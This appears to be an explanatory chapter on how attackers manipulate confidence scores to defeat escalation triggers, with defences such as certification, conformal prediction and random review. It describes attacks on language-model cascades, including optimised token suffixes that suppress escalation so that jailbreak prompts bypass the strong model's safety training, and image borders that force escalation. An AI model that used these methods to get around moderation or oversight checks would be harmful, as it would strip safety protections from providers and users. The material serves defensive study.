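In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a robust detector can be used to build a robust, though very slow, classifier. This result offers a way to check claims that a detector is robust without designing a new attack for each one.

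The proof defines a detector as any classifier that can reject an input, so the result also covers confidence triggers and ensembles. A detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Rejecting x itself counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

The classifier receives an image x', which may be an altered version of x, and works as follows:

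1. Run the detector on x'. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x', search all images within ε/2 of x' for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved x' by at most ε/2 from x. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x' and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image x'' instead, but then

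distance(x, x'') ≤ distance(x, x') + distance(x', x'') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to ε, so if it accepts x'', the label must be correct. The classifier is therefore correct for every alteration of size up to ε/2.

Suppose, for example, that the detector is robust to changes of 8 brightness steps, and an attacker raises a pixel from its genuine value of 100 to 104. If the detector rejects 104, the classifier searches values from 100 to 108. All of them are within 8 of the genuine value, so any value the detector accepts gets the right label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

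He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it, which resembles PRO's search for a nearby loss of confidence. It therefore raises false alarms on genuine images close to a decision boundary. If the classifier is robust on only 60% of images, the detector is guaranteed to accept and correctly label only 60% of genuine ones.

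### Checking published claims

Letting a system reject inputs therefore at most roughly doubles the size of attack it can withstand, unless slow computation can produce classifiers much more robust than any yet built. Tramèr used this result to examine 14 published detectors. For most of them, he subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100% to estimate the minimum robust accuracy that the detector's results implied. He then compared this estimate with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier against attacks half the size.

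One CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged up to 20% of genuine images, missed up to 19% of attacks and made ordinary classification errors on 5% of images. These error rates imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56%, but the best classifier achieved 10% at the corresponding distance. Another detector's results implied a robust accuracy of 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Twelve of the 14 sets of results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

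Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Some did try adaptive attacks but probably made them too weak. One paper on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that much freedom could replace one genuine digit with another, which no detector could be expected to notice. Yet the paper reported that its detector missed at most 5% of attacks.

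Passing the check doesn't prove that a detector works. Hosseini and colleagues defeated one of the two detectors with plausible results, the noise-based one. Its implied robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66%, below the best classifier's 79%.

The proof does not rule out a good detector. Robust classification may be possible, since people easily recognise slightly altered images. The classifier in the proof is also impractical, because searching every nearby image is intractable for a deep network. A fast detector could therefore exist without an equally robust fast classifier. Tramèr doubts that this difference in speed explains the published results. Evidence suggests that lack of training data limits robustness more than lack of computing power does, and his classifier needs no more data than the detector did.

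The argument also covers only worst-case attacks. A detector that fails against an informed attacker may still be useful for stopping people who don't know about it. The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches either, because it requires a measure of distance in which two small changes made together are never larger than the sum of their sizes. Two small patches at opposite corners of a photograph break that rule, since a single patch covering both would have to fill most of the image.

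## Language-model pipelines that escalate on low confidence

When a detector rejects an input, many language-model services pass it to a larger model. A smaller model answers every query first, software computes a confidence score for the answer, and the service calls the larger model only if that score is too low. Engineers call this a cascade. In routing, by contrast, software picks a model before any of them has answered.

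Cascades exist mainly to save money. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, trace most current designs to FrugalGPT, a 2023 system whose developers reported savings of up to 98.3% over a single strong model, with only slightly worse results. If c is the cheap model's score and γ the threshold, the rule is

final answer = weak model's answer if c ≥ γ, strong model's answer if c < γ

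Providers often choose γ to produce a target deferral rate. To escalate 10% of queries, for example, a provider sets γ at the score below which 10% of ordinary queries fall. If the weak model costs 1 unit per query and the strong one 10, the average cost is then 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units. An attacker who forces every query to escalate raises the average to 11 units, which is more than the 10 units the provider would pay to use only the strong model.

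### Five ways to score an answer

The simplest score is the answer-token probability. If the model must reply to a multiple-choice question with a letter, its first token is the answer, and the probability of that token is the score.

Longer answers need a score for the whole text. One such score is inverse perplexity, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This average can hide one doubtful token, just as it can hide one doubtful digit in a text recogniser's output.

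A provider can also sample several answers to the same query and measure how far they agree. One crude measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. "The answer is B" and "The answer is C" contradict each other but score 0.6, because they share three words out of five, while two correct answers in different words may score much lower.

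As with document readers, a service can also simply ask the model to state its confidence, for example "80%".

FrugalGPT and many of its successors use a separate model to judge, from the query and the weak model's answer, whether to stop or continue. Sun and colleagues call this model the decision module. It is usually a small language model such as BERT, because a large one would cancel out the savings.

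### Forcing escalation with a picture frame

A user may mount an under-confidence attack on a cascade to get the strong model's answer at the weak model's price. *FORCED DEFERRAL* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2026) presents such an attack against models that answer questions about images. The attack shrinks the original picture to fit inside a patterned border 16 pixels wide, which covers about 14% of the 448-by-448-pixel image, and leaves the question unchanged.

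The researchers optimised each border once, on a training set, and then reused it on new images. Optimising a border requires the weak model's logits, which an attacker can get if the model's weights are public or, less reliably, by practising on a model from the same family. The attacker does not need to know the provider's score or threshold.

An attacker might try to maximise the entropy of every token, which pushes the model towards giving each word in its vocabulary the same probability. Liu and colleagues chose a gentler target because they wanted the strong model to answer correctly afterwards. They took the weak model's logits z_t for each token of its answer to the unaltered image and divided them by a temperature T greater than 1:

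q_t = softmax(z_t / T)

Logits of 6, 2 and 1, for instance, give the top token a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.69 at a temperature of 3. The order of the tokens stays the same. The search then looks for the border that minimises

average over images and tokens of KL( q_t ‖ p_t )

where p_t is the model's distribution when it sees the border. At each position, the model receives the earlier words of its own clean answer, so the two distributions always refer to the same point in the text. Flatter distributions lower most scores at once, which is why the attacker can ignore the choice of score.

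The table shows mean scores on MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about images from many subjects. The weak models were Gemma4-E2B and Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Score | Gemma, clean | Gemma, border | Qwen, clean | Qwen, border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Agreement of five answers | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

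The fall in agreement is larger than it looks because Liu and colleagues also compared each answer with itself. Those five of the 25 comparisons always score 1, so the average can't go below 0.2. If they are excluded, the fall in Qwen's agreement is from 0.35 to 0.05.

The mean answer-token probability of 0.04 is strangely low. A model that spread its probability evenly over four answer letters would give each one 0.25, so the lower figure suggests that much of the probability went to other tokens. A provider could treat such scores as a sign of tampering, although an attacker who expected this could design a milder border that lowers confidence only just past the threshold.

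With thresholds fixed on clean data, the border sent nearly all queries to the strong model at most settings, including those meant to escalate only a few. Ordinary blur left the escalation rate close to normal. Adding an instruction for the model to argue against its own first choice raised the rate moderately. The test used only one blur strength, so it doesn't rule out that a different blur could trigger mass escalation. But a blur heavy enough to do that might also make the picture unreadable to the strong model.

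The borders also worked on datasets other than the one they were optimised on. A border optimised for Qwen on MMBench, a general set of image questions, made the pipeline escalate almost all questions in MMMU and in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Compressing the image weakened the attack more than adding noise or reducing the number of colours did, but it did not return the escalation rate to normal.

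The user does get better answers. The next table gives the accuracy of cascades that use answer-token probability as the confidence score and normally escalate 10% of queries. The strong models were Gemma4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Benchmark | Gemma, clean | Gemma, border | Qwen, clean | Qwen, border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% | 42.0% | 59.7% |
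| ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 94.9% |

The MMBench figures come from only 117 test questions. Accuracy also usually rose when the strong model came from the other family. An exception was ScienceQA with Qwen as the weak model and Gemma as the strong one, where accuracy was 87.6%, slightly below the clean Qwen cascade's.

The choice of target affected accuracy. For the Gemma cascade on MMBench, accuracy was 72.7% with a border that maximised entropy, which was worse than with no attack, and 86.3% with a pattern spread over the whole image.

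The trigger in this study worked if judged only by the accuracy of the answers, because a better model took over and was right more often, but the provider bears the cost.

### Attacking the answer and the decision together

Sun and colleagues studied attackers who want to cause wrong answers as well as higher bills. They tested 33 cascades, 23 with two answering models and ten with three, on tasks including news classification, question answering and arithmetic. Their attack appends a short string of tokens to the query. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the weak model and the decision module.

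The search alternates between adding tokens that make the weak model answer wrongly and adding tokens that steer the decision module, starting with the wrong answer. Tokens that steer the decision module can accidentally restore the right answer, so when choosing them the search first looks for candidates that leave the wrong answer unchanged. If it finds none, it looks for candidates that change it to another wrong answer.

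A setting p controls the attacker's goal once the weak model answers a query incorrectly. At p = 0, the attacker tries to make the cascade stop and return the wrong answer, while at p = 1 the attacker tries to send the query to the strong model. If the weak model still answers correctly, the attacker always pushes the query toward the strong model, whatever the value of p.

The table shows results on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, for a cascade of Qwen2.5-3B and the larger Phi-3.5-MoE, with DistilBERT as the decision module. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted by the size of the model that processes them.

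| Condition | Accuracy | Escalated | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.0% | 42.0% | 102 |
| Strong model alone, no attack | 86.5% | 100% | 277 |
| Random tokens added | 68.5% | 77.5% | 215 |
| Attack on weak model only | 70.0% | 87.0% | 243 |
| Attack on decision module only | 53.5% | 60.5% | 168 |
| Joint attack, escalation suppressed | 16.0% | 26.0% | 61 |
| Joint attack, escalation forced | 66.0% | 91.0% | 255 |

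Sun and colleagues report that their attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token cost by up to 148.9%. The largest fall in accuracy came from suppressing escalation in a three-model cascade, where accuracy on SQuAD2.0 went from 81.0% to 12.5%, a relative drop of 84.6%. The largest rise in cost came from the opposite attack, which increased escalation, on a different cascade. Suppressing escalation made the cascade cheaper because it seldom called the strong model, so a provider who monitored only cost would see a saving.

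Random tokens made the weak model less accurate, and the decision module escalated almost twice as many queries, as a fail-safe should. The joint attack that used optimised tokens to suppress escalation caused far more errors than untouched queries did, but fewer escalations. Noise and many-step attacks on image classifiers show a similar contrast, although here the score came from a judging model and the attack targeted it directly.

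### Why one part is not enough

An attack on only the weak model is partly self-defeating, because the decision module reads the answer as well as the query and is more likely to escalate when the answer is wrong. In the table, escalation rose to 87%, and the strong model then corrected many of the errors.

An attack on the decision module alone can only change which of the weak model's answers are escalated. In this experiment, the attack tried to make the cascade escalate correct answers and stop on wrong ones. If the weak model is right on 70% of queries and the strong model is right on 90% of those, the cascade would still be right 63% of the time even if the attack reversed every decision. To lower accuracy further, the attacker has to make the weak model's answers worse too.

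For a cascade of two models, Sun and colleagues' analysis reduces to

P(cascade wrong) − P(strong model wrong) = P(stop) × (e_w − e_s)

where e_w and e_s are the error rates that the weak and strong models have, or would have, on the queries where the cascade stops. Suppose it stops on 60% of ordinary queries, with error rates of 8% and 5%. The cascade then makes 1.8 percentage points more errors than the strong model alone. If an attack raises the share of stops to 75% and the error rates to 95% and 35%, the gap grows to 45 points. The joint attack increases both factors in the product.

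Sun and colleagues conclude from this formula that a cascade is generally less accurate than its strongest model, even without an attack. They assume that the strong model is at least as accurate as the weak model on the queries the weak model keeps. They call this a mild condition, but it did not always hold in their experiments. On a set of headlines about the price of gold, a cascade of GPT-2 and Phi-3-medium scored 78%, while Phi-3-medium alone scored 76%. A good decision module can leave the small model the queries it handles better. The formula still explains how an attacker does damage, but on ordinary data a cascade is not always less accurate than its strongest model.

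Forcing escalation did not restore accuracy. In the last row of the table, 91% of queries reached the strong model, yet accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 86.5% for the same model on unaltered queries. The strong model receives the same added tokens, which mislead it too. Liu and colleagues designed their border to avoid this. Escalation therefore helps only if the next reader can handle the altered input, and a designer has to test that separately.

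In three-model cascades, attacks on the second escalation decision reduced accuracy less than attacks on the first. When attacks suppressed escalation, accuracy on SQuAD2.0 fell to 28.5% if they targeted the second stage and to 12.5% if they targeted the first. Forcing escalation cost more at the second stage because those queries went on to the largest model.

### Transfer to commercial models and simple filters

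An attacker without access to the cascade can prepare the tokens on a different cascade. Sun and colleagues optimised tokens on small open models and applied them unchanged to cascades of commercial models. The cascade's accuracy fell from 93.5% to about 75% for GPT-3.5-Turbo backed by a version of GPT-4o, and from 94.0% to 74.5% for Grok-3-mini backed by Claude Opus 4.5. In the Grok cascade, the decision module's accuracy dropped from 96% to 74%.

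The commercial models were much harder to mislead than the open ones, but the tests still used small public models as decision modules. The module used with Grok and the one in the cascade where the attack was prepared were both versions of BERT. A provider with a private decision module might do better, but the results don't show by how much.

Sun and colleagues also tried filters that look for unnatural text. On the gold headlines, the joint attack with escalation suppressed had lowered accuracy from 78% to 23%. Filtering out improbable words raised accuracy to 42%, filtering out odd characters raised it to 50%, and looking for unusually short tokens raised it to 41.5%. Stricter settings caught more attacks but damaged more harmless queries. At its strictest, the token-length filter caught 79% of these attacks and wrongly altered 45.5% of harmless headlines.

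### Confidence in words

A model's stated confidence is generated text, and it need not match the model's token probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested stated confidence under adversarial attack on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are old, so the paper's exact figures may not apply to current ones.

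One study began with sentences that other researchers had altered to fool text classifiers. The altered sentences reduced the models' accuracy, but their stated confidence stayed high, falling by at most 5%, even though the alterations weren't designed to preserve it. A supplier who attacked such a model would need little extra effort to avoid triggering escalation.

Obadinma and Zhu then attacked the stated confidence itself, always trying to lower it. One method finds the words whose removal lowers the confidence most and replaces them with synonyms or misspellings. Another swaps, replaces or removes words at random and keeps the changes that lower the confidence. On ordinary questions, the random method lowered the stated confidence for 42.5% of examples, by an average of 17.6 points where it worked. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right.

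How models were asked for their confidence made a large difference. Those that gave a confidence score for each step of their reasoning had lower confidence to begin with, and it fell further. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered general-knowledge questions with step-by-step scores, selected typos reduced its confidence on 84.5% of the questions, by an average of 36 points.

A reusable string of words in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a service gives its model) had less consistent effects. The largest average drop was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B. Averaged over all settings, the drop was 10.3 points for that model and 1.6 for GPT-3.5-turbo. An attacker needs access to the system prompt to plant such a string, and a supplier sending an invoice would not normally have that access.

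The most awkward finding for designers is that the tested models' stated confidence seems to have depended only weakly on whether the question made sense. Obadinma and Zhu simply deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, while the answers changed more and more. Confidence responded strongly to phrases that told the model how confident to be. An attacker who can add text to the model's input may therefore be able to get the score they want by asking for it.

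Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They expect such attacks to be possible but to have less room to raise it, since the models were already so confident. Even without an attack, confidence that high is a problem for a fail-safe trigger, which escalates only when confidence is low.

One defence, paraphrasing each prompt before passing it to the model, distorted confidence scores even without an attack, raising Llama-3-8B's average by 24.8 points in one setting. Another defence, a filter for improbable text, missed most of the attacks.

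### Learning when to defer

A low score says that the weak model is unsure. It doesn't say that anyone else would do better. In learned deferral, a model learns from past cases which of several experts, human or machine, should handle each input. If a mistake costs 1 and consulting expert j costs b_j, the best choice for input x is the expert with the lowest value of

P(expert j is wrong | x) + b_j

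Suppose the weak model is free and has a 40% chance of being wrong, while the strong model costs 0.1 and has a 35% chance of being wrong. Adding price to chance of error gives 0.40 for the weak model and 0.45 for the strong one, so the service should keep the weak model's answer even though its confidence is only 0.6. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the service would escalate the query and waste money.

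Guarantees for such rules usually concern consistency, which means that if training minimises a loss function that is easy to optimise, the rule's true loss also approaches its minimum. A robust version replaces the true loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing that input within a set limit.

The guarantee is a useful training target but a weak assurance for someone who needs a fail-safe, because it compares the trained rule with the best rule available. If an altered invoice misleads every expert on the list, even the best available rule leads to the wrong payment. The guarantee also doesn't cover alterations outside the limit, such as a border that covers 14% of the page when the limit allows only faint changes to each pixel.

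### Moderation and harmful requests

Escalation also determines which model handles a harmful request. Sun and colleagues tested this on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful prompts, using another model to judge whether each reply was unsafe. Without an attack, the cascade of Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-MoE blocked 97.0% of the requests, almost as many as the strong model alone. Suppressing escalation reduced this to 18.0%, because the strong model's safety training gave no protection against requests that never reached it. Forcing escalation reduced it to 86.5%.

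A moderation model, which labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, has a similar problem if its confidence determines what a person reviews. It can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on attacks. Suppose the model labels 10,000 prompts with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 9,500 right, which is perfect calibration. If 200 of those prompts are attempts to evade it and it mislabels 150 of them, it is 25% accurate on the attempts and 96% accurate on the other 9,800 prompts. A provider has to measure calibration on adversarial prompts separately, and repeat the test when the attacks change.

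### What one false score does further down

A cascade's confidence score determines which models process the input. If an attack makes the weaker model misread a page but keeps its score high, the stronger model never receives the page, and later stages receive only the misread text.

The damage depends partly on how a pipeline combines its scores. Suppose three stages report 0.80, 0.97 and 0.85, and the company flags any invoice whose average is below 0.9. The average is 0.87, so the invoice goes to a clerk. An attacker who raises only the first score to 0.99 lifts the average to 0.94, and the invoice is no longer flagged. A rule that applied the same threshold to the lowest score would still flag it, because the third score is 0.85. But that rule makes false alarms easier to cause, because an attacker needs to lower only one of the three scores.

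Forced escalation can also stop other people's queries from being escalated. Liu and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed, but a provider might adjust γ to live traffic so that 10% of queries always go to the strong model. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 queries carry the border and score near 0.04, while no other query scores below 0.2. The new threshold then falls between the two groups, so only the bordered images go to the strong model. The weak model answers every other query, including those it is likely to get wrong.

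## Triggers that do not trust the raw score

Anyone who controls a system's input has some control over its confidence scores. A designer can limit how far a small change to the input moves the score, or add triggers that do not use the score. How well either works depends on what the attacker can change, and on whether the attacker wants the system to accept errors or reject correct outputs.

### Training a model to doubt altered images

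Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label attacked images correctly. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead trained networks to assign low confidence to these images, so that a confidence threshold would reject them.

During training, the method alters each image, within a size limit ε, to make the network as confident as possible in a wrong label. The network then learns to output a mixture of the right label and an even spread over all K classes:

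target for the correct class = λ + (1 − λ)/K

target for every other class = (1 − λ)/K

λ = (1 − size of change / ε)^ρ

For an unaltered image, λ is 1 and the network learns full confidence. At the size limit, λ is 0 and every class gets an equal share. The constant ρ sets how fast confidence falls in between. With ten classes and ρ = 2, an image altered by half the limit has a target of 0.325 for the correct class and 0.075 for each of the others.

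A network trained this way also tends to give low confidence to changes beyond the training limit, where ordinary adversarial training protects poorly. Stutz and colleagues trained only on changes with a per-pixel limit, yet their networks also became more robust to larger changes, to changes measured in other ways and to adversarial frames around the picture. The networks were also more accurate than those with ordinary adversarial training. In unusually demanding tests, seven attacks adapted to maximise confidence directly ran for up to 5,000 steps from as many as 50 random starting points, and an image counted as a failure if any attack succeeded.

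The same training makes life easier for someone who wants false alarms, because a small step in a direction the network has learned to doubt lowers its confidence. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, tested this with an under-confidence attack that minimises

L = −ln p_y − (w/K) · (ln p_1 + … + ln p_K)

Here y is the correct class. The first term keeps the label right, and the second pulls the probabilities towards an even spread. With ten classes and w at 5, the loss is lowest when the correct class has a score of 0.25 and each of the others has about 0.08. The output is still correct, but any ordinary threshold would reject it. In one example, a standard classifier's confidence in its label for a photograph of a Samoyed dog fell from 40.1% to 2.3% without the label changing.

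On CIFAR-10, networks with confidence-calibrated training were more sensitive to this attack than networks with ordinary adversarial training. Networks trained on the under-confident images themselves were the least affected. The evidence is thin, consisting of curves for one small architecture in an unfinished draft with two empty results tables. The attack needs access to the model. When it had access to ResNet-18, it left the network's average confidence 69 percentage points below its accuracy, but images prepared on two other networks produced almost no such gap.

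Confidence-calibrated training therefore suits a company that mainly worries about a supplier trying to get a false amount accepted. Ordinary adversarial training may be better if the company's main concern is having to do many needless reviews.

### Proving how far a score can move

Training gives no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried. A certificate does, for changes up to a stated size. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by adding random noise to many copies of an image and averaging the model's scores. Nearby images have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the average cannot change quickly. If the averaged score for a class is p, then after any change of Euclidean length at most R it lies between

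Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and a genuine 1 has an averaged score of 0.02 for the 9. A change of length 0.25 can raise that score to at most 0.06, and a change of length 1 can raise it to at most 0.48, so no attack of either size can get past a threshold of 0.9.

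The company sees only the image it receives, so it has to apply the bound from that image back to the genuine scan. If the received image has an averaged score of 0.9 for the 9, every image within 0.25 of it, including the genuine scan, scores at least 0.78 for the 9. The lower bound stays above a half for changes of length up to 0.64. A threshold of 0.9 on the averaged score is therefore a certified trigger for changes up to that length, apart from a small allowance for estimating the average from a limited number of copies.

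A change of length 0.64 is small for a large image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains about 150,000 brightness values, and a change of that length spread evenly over them moves each by less than half a step on a 256-level scale. Experiments commonly limit the change to eight steps per value, which allows a length of about 12.

The formula is also pessimistic, because it assumes that each noisy copy scores either 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues tighten it by using the whole distribution of scores. In their extreme example, every copy scores exactly 0.55. The basic formula certifies only a tiny change, although the distribution shows no sign that the score can move. Their approach also keeps the confidence information that most certificates discard. A method that counts votes treats a copy classified with 51% confidence the same as one classified with 99%, so a label can be provably stable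 even if the model had low confidence in it on every copy.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) reports a small test of such bounds on CIFAR-100 images that attackers had altered to raise or lower confidence. The lower bound was smaller on average for images altered to lower confidence, but the margins of error were too wide to conclude much more. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extends the guarantee from single scores to a model's calibration, which would help a company that treats a score of 0.9 as a probability.

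### The cost of a certified trigger

A system can use a certificate as the trigger, acting on certified outputs and escalating the rest. The obstacle is computation, since a typical certificate needs about 2,000 model runs per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of those runs with a quick check on one noisy copy of the image. The check can be as simple as comparing the top score with a threshold. They use a sample of ordinary inputs to set how strict the check is, so that on average at most 5% of inputs have a label changed by an attack and still pass.

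The table shows their results on ImageNet for changes of length 0.14.

| Trigger | Images certified | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Quick check alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Quick check, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

Fifty of the runs in each row are for choosing the label, so the quick check takes only one run. The measured error rate was 2.3%, within the limit.

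The full certificate protects each certified image separately (apart from a small chance of sampling error), while the quick check guarantees only an average. Even if someone attacked all of 10,000 invoices, at most 500 would be expected to pass with a changed reading. But a fraudster with many genuine invoices to choose from can look for one of the vulnerable 500 instead of sending one at random. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the quick check's guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or group.

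Both versions allow for an attacker who knows everything about the model except the random noise, which the company must draw afresh for each input. They prove only that a small change did not alter a reading, not that the reading is correct, so a recogniser's misreading of a genuine scan can be certified. If a forger composes the whole page, there is no genuine version for the certificate to refer to.

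### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. A company takes n labelled examples that it did not use for training and records 1 minus the score of the correct label for each. It sorts these numbers and takes the one in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate it will accept. With 999 examples and α at 0.1, that is the 900th smallest. If its value is 0.75, the set for a new input contains every label that scores at least 0.25.

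The set then includes the right label at least 90% of the time, whatever the model. This share is usually called coverage, but "hit rate" is clearer here because "coverage" also means the share of inputs a trigger accepts. The guarantee requires the new input to be exchangeable with the examples, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

A natural trigger acts only when the set contains exactly one label. The noisy scan from the earlier example scored 0.61 for the 1, 0.28 for the 9 and 0.11 for the 4. Its set contains the 1 and the 9, so the scan goes to a clerk. The finished attack scored above 0.999 for the 9, so its set contains only the 9 and the wrong reading goes through. The guarantee does not hold for that image because the attacker chose it to be unlike the examples.

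### Robust sets and their size

A robust version restores the guarantee by keeping every label that might have belonged in the set before a change of limited size. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, do this with one noisy copy of each input. They aim for a higher hit rate than they need, so that an attack cannot push it below the target:

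required hit rate = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ )

where r is the largest change they allow for. For a target of 90%, with r at 0.25 and σ at 0.5, the required rate is 96.3%.

Higher hit rates need larger sets. The table shows the price on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a guaranteed hit rate of 90%.

| Largest change covered | Average labels per set | Sets with one label | Sets with at most ten |
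|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14 | 13.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 8.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.50 | 98 | 3.6% | 25.2% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

A company that acted only on single labels would automate 8% of its decisions at a length of 0.25 and none at a length of 1. A more accurate model gives smaller sets. The method needs only one run per input, so it can use large models that would otherwise be too slow. One pipeline processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while a method that used 128 noisy copies of each image took almost six hours.

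Other methods restrict the network itself. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, build networks whose outputs can change by no more than the input does. The most an attack can add to or subtract from a label's score then follows from multiplication:

largest change in score = L_n · L_s · ε

where L_n limits how fast the network's output changes and L_s how fast the score changes with that output. On ImageNet, with changes of length at most 0.02, the sets contained 111 labels on average, and an earlier method returned all 1,000. The two sets of ImageNet figures come from different networks, so 111 and 14 are not a fair contest, but on CIFAR-10 Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than the Lipschitz method at small sizes of change.

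Massena and colleagues offer a less demanding use for the same bound. A company can keep its ordinary small sets and use a separate batch of labelled data to calculate how far an attack could lower their hit rate. With high probability, the result holds for every size of attack at once. The company can use it to decide when to stop relying on the trigger, though it does not make the trigger safer. They also found a mathematical error in earlier guarantees of this kind, so older certified figures need checking.

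### Calibrating on attacked examples

A company might instead choose its conformal threshold on attacked examples, but this works only if it guesses the attack correctly. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, show that stronger attacks during calibration produce larger prediction sets and a higher hit rate. If nobody knows how strong the real attack will be, no choice of threshold can meet a target of 90% exactly. A company can accept a band, such as 87% to 93%, and calibrate so that the hit rate stays within it for a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on stronger attacks shifts that range towards stronger attacks without widening it. Qian and Xing's experiments used the single-step gradient attack, which is weaker than the attacks a determined attacker could use.

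*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested the idea on language models that sort network traffic into five categories, four of which are kinds of attack or probing. The system sends a connection to a human analyst unless the prediction set contains exactly one label. Li altered only the features that a sender was assumed to control, such as the number of packets sent.

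On the CIC-IDS-2018 benchmark, random changes lowered the hit rate from a target of 95% to 39%. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of changes restored it to 95%, but the average set then contained 4.2 of the five labels, or 4.5 when the changes were larger. Sets that large are almost useless because they send nearly everything to the analysts. On another benchmark, HIKARI-2021, the hit rate recovered from 85% to 95% and most sets still had about one label. The results differed because a new threshold can let more labels in but can't correct the model's ranking of them. After the changes, the right label stayed among the top two in HIKARI-2021, but it was in the top two only 59% of the time in CIC-IDS-2018.

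The restored guarantee covers random changes but not those chosen by an attacker. Li also simulated an attacker who tried 20 changes for each connection, checked the model's score for each and kept the worst. The hit rate fell to about 87% for one model and between 76% and 79% for another. When the attacker chose the changes using a different model, the hit rate stayed close to its target. Hiding scores from users may therefore help, although someone with a copy of the model can still get them.

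### Reviewing documents at random

Random review, unlike all these methods, does not depend on a model's output. Suppose a company processes 10,000 documents a day, ten of them attacked, and its clerks can review 200. If they review the 200 lowest-scoring documents and the attacked ones score high, they will find none of them, however long the attacks continue.

If it picks the 200 at random, each attacked document has a 2% chance of selection. The chance of finding at least one in a day is

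1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 = 0.18

and over 30 days, with 300 attacked documents, it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^300 = 0.998

The attacker cannot change these figures by changing the score, but the figures depend on how often he attacks and on whether clerks recognise what they see.

| Attacked documents per day | Share that clerks recognise | Found within a day | Found within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 2% | 45% |
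| 10 | half | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | all | 18% | 99.8% |
| 50 | all | 64% | above 99.9% |

A clerk who compares the scan of the altered invoice with the amount in the payment system should easily spot the error, because a person reads 1,400 where the software recorded 9,400. The extracted text alone would not reveal it. The company must also choose documents for review unpredictably. If it reviews every fiftieth document, a supplier who learns the pattern can time his submissions to avoid review.

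Random review reveals a campaign but is poor at stopping a single theft. On average, 49 attacked documents go through before the clerks find the first, and a fraudster who sends one large invoice and disappears has a 98% chance of avoiding review. Even if the clerks find nothing in a day's 200 random documents, up to 1.5% of that day's documents, or 150, could still be bad at the usual 95% confidence level. After a month without a find, the limit falls to about five a day.

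The company can keep reviewing low scores, which still catches ordinary misreadings. If it splits its clerks' time equally between low-scoring documents and random review, the random half has a 95% chance of exposing the campaign within 30 days. The company should reserve that half even when low-scoring documents pile up. Otherwise an attacker who forces escalations can use up the time meant for random review.

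### Evidence from outside the input

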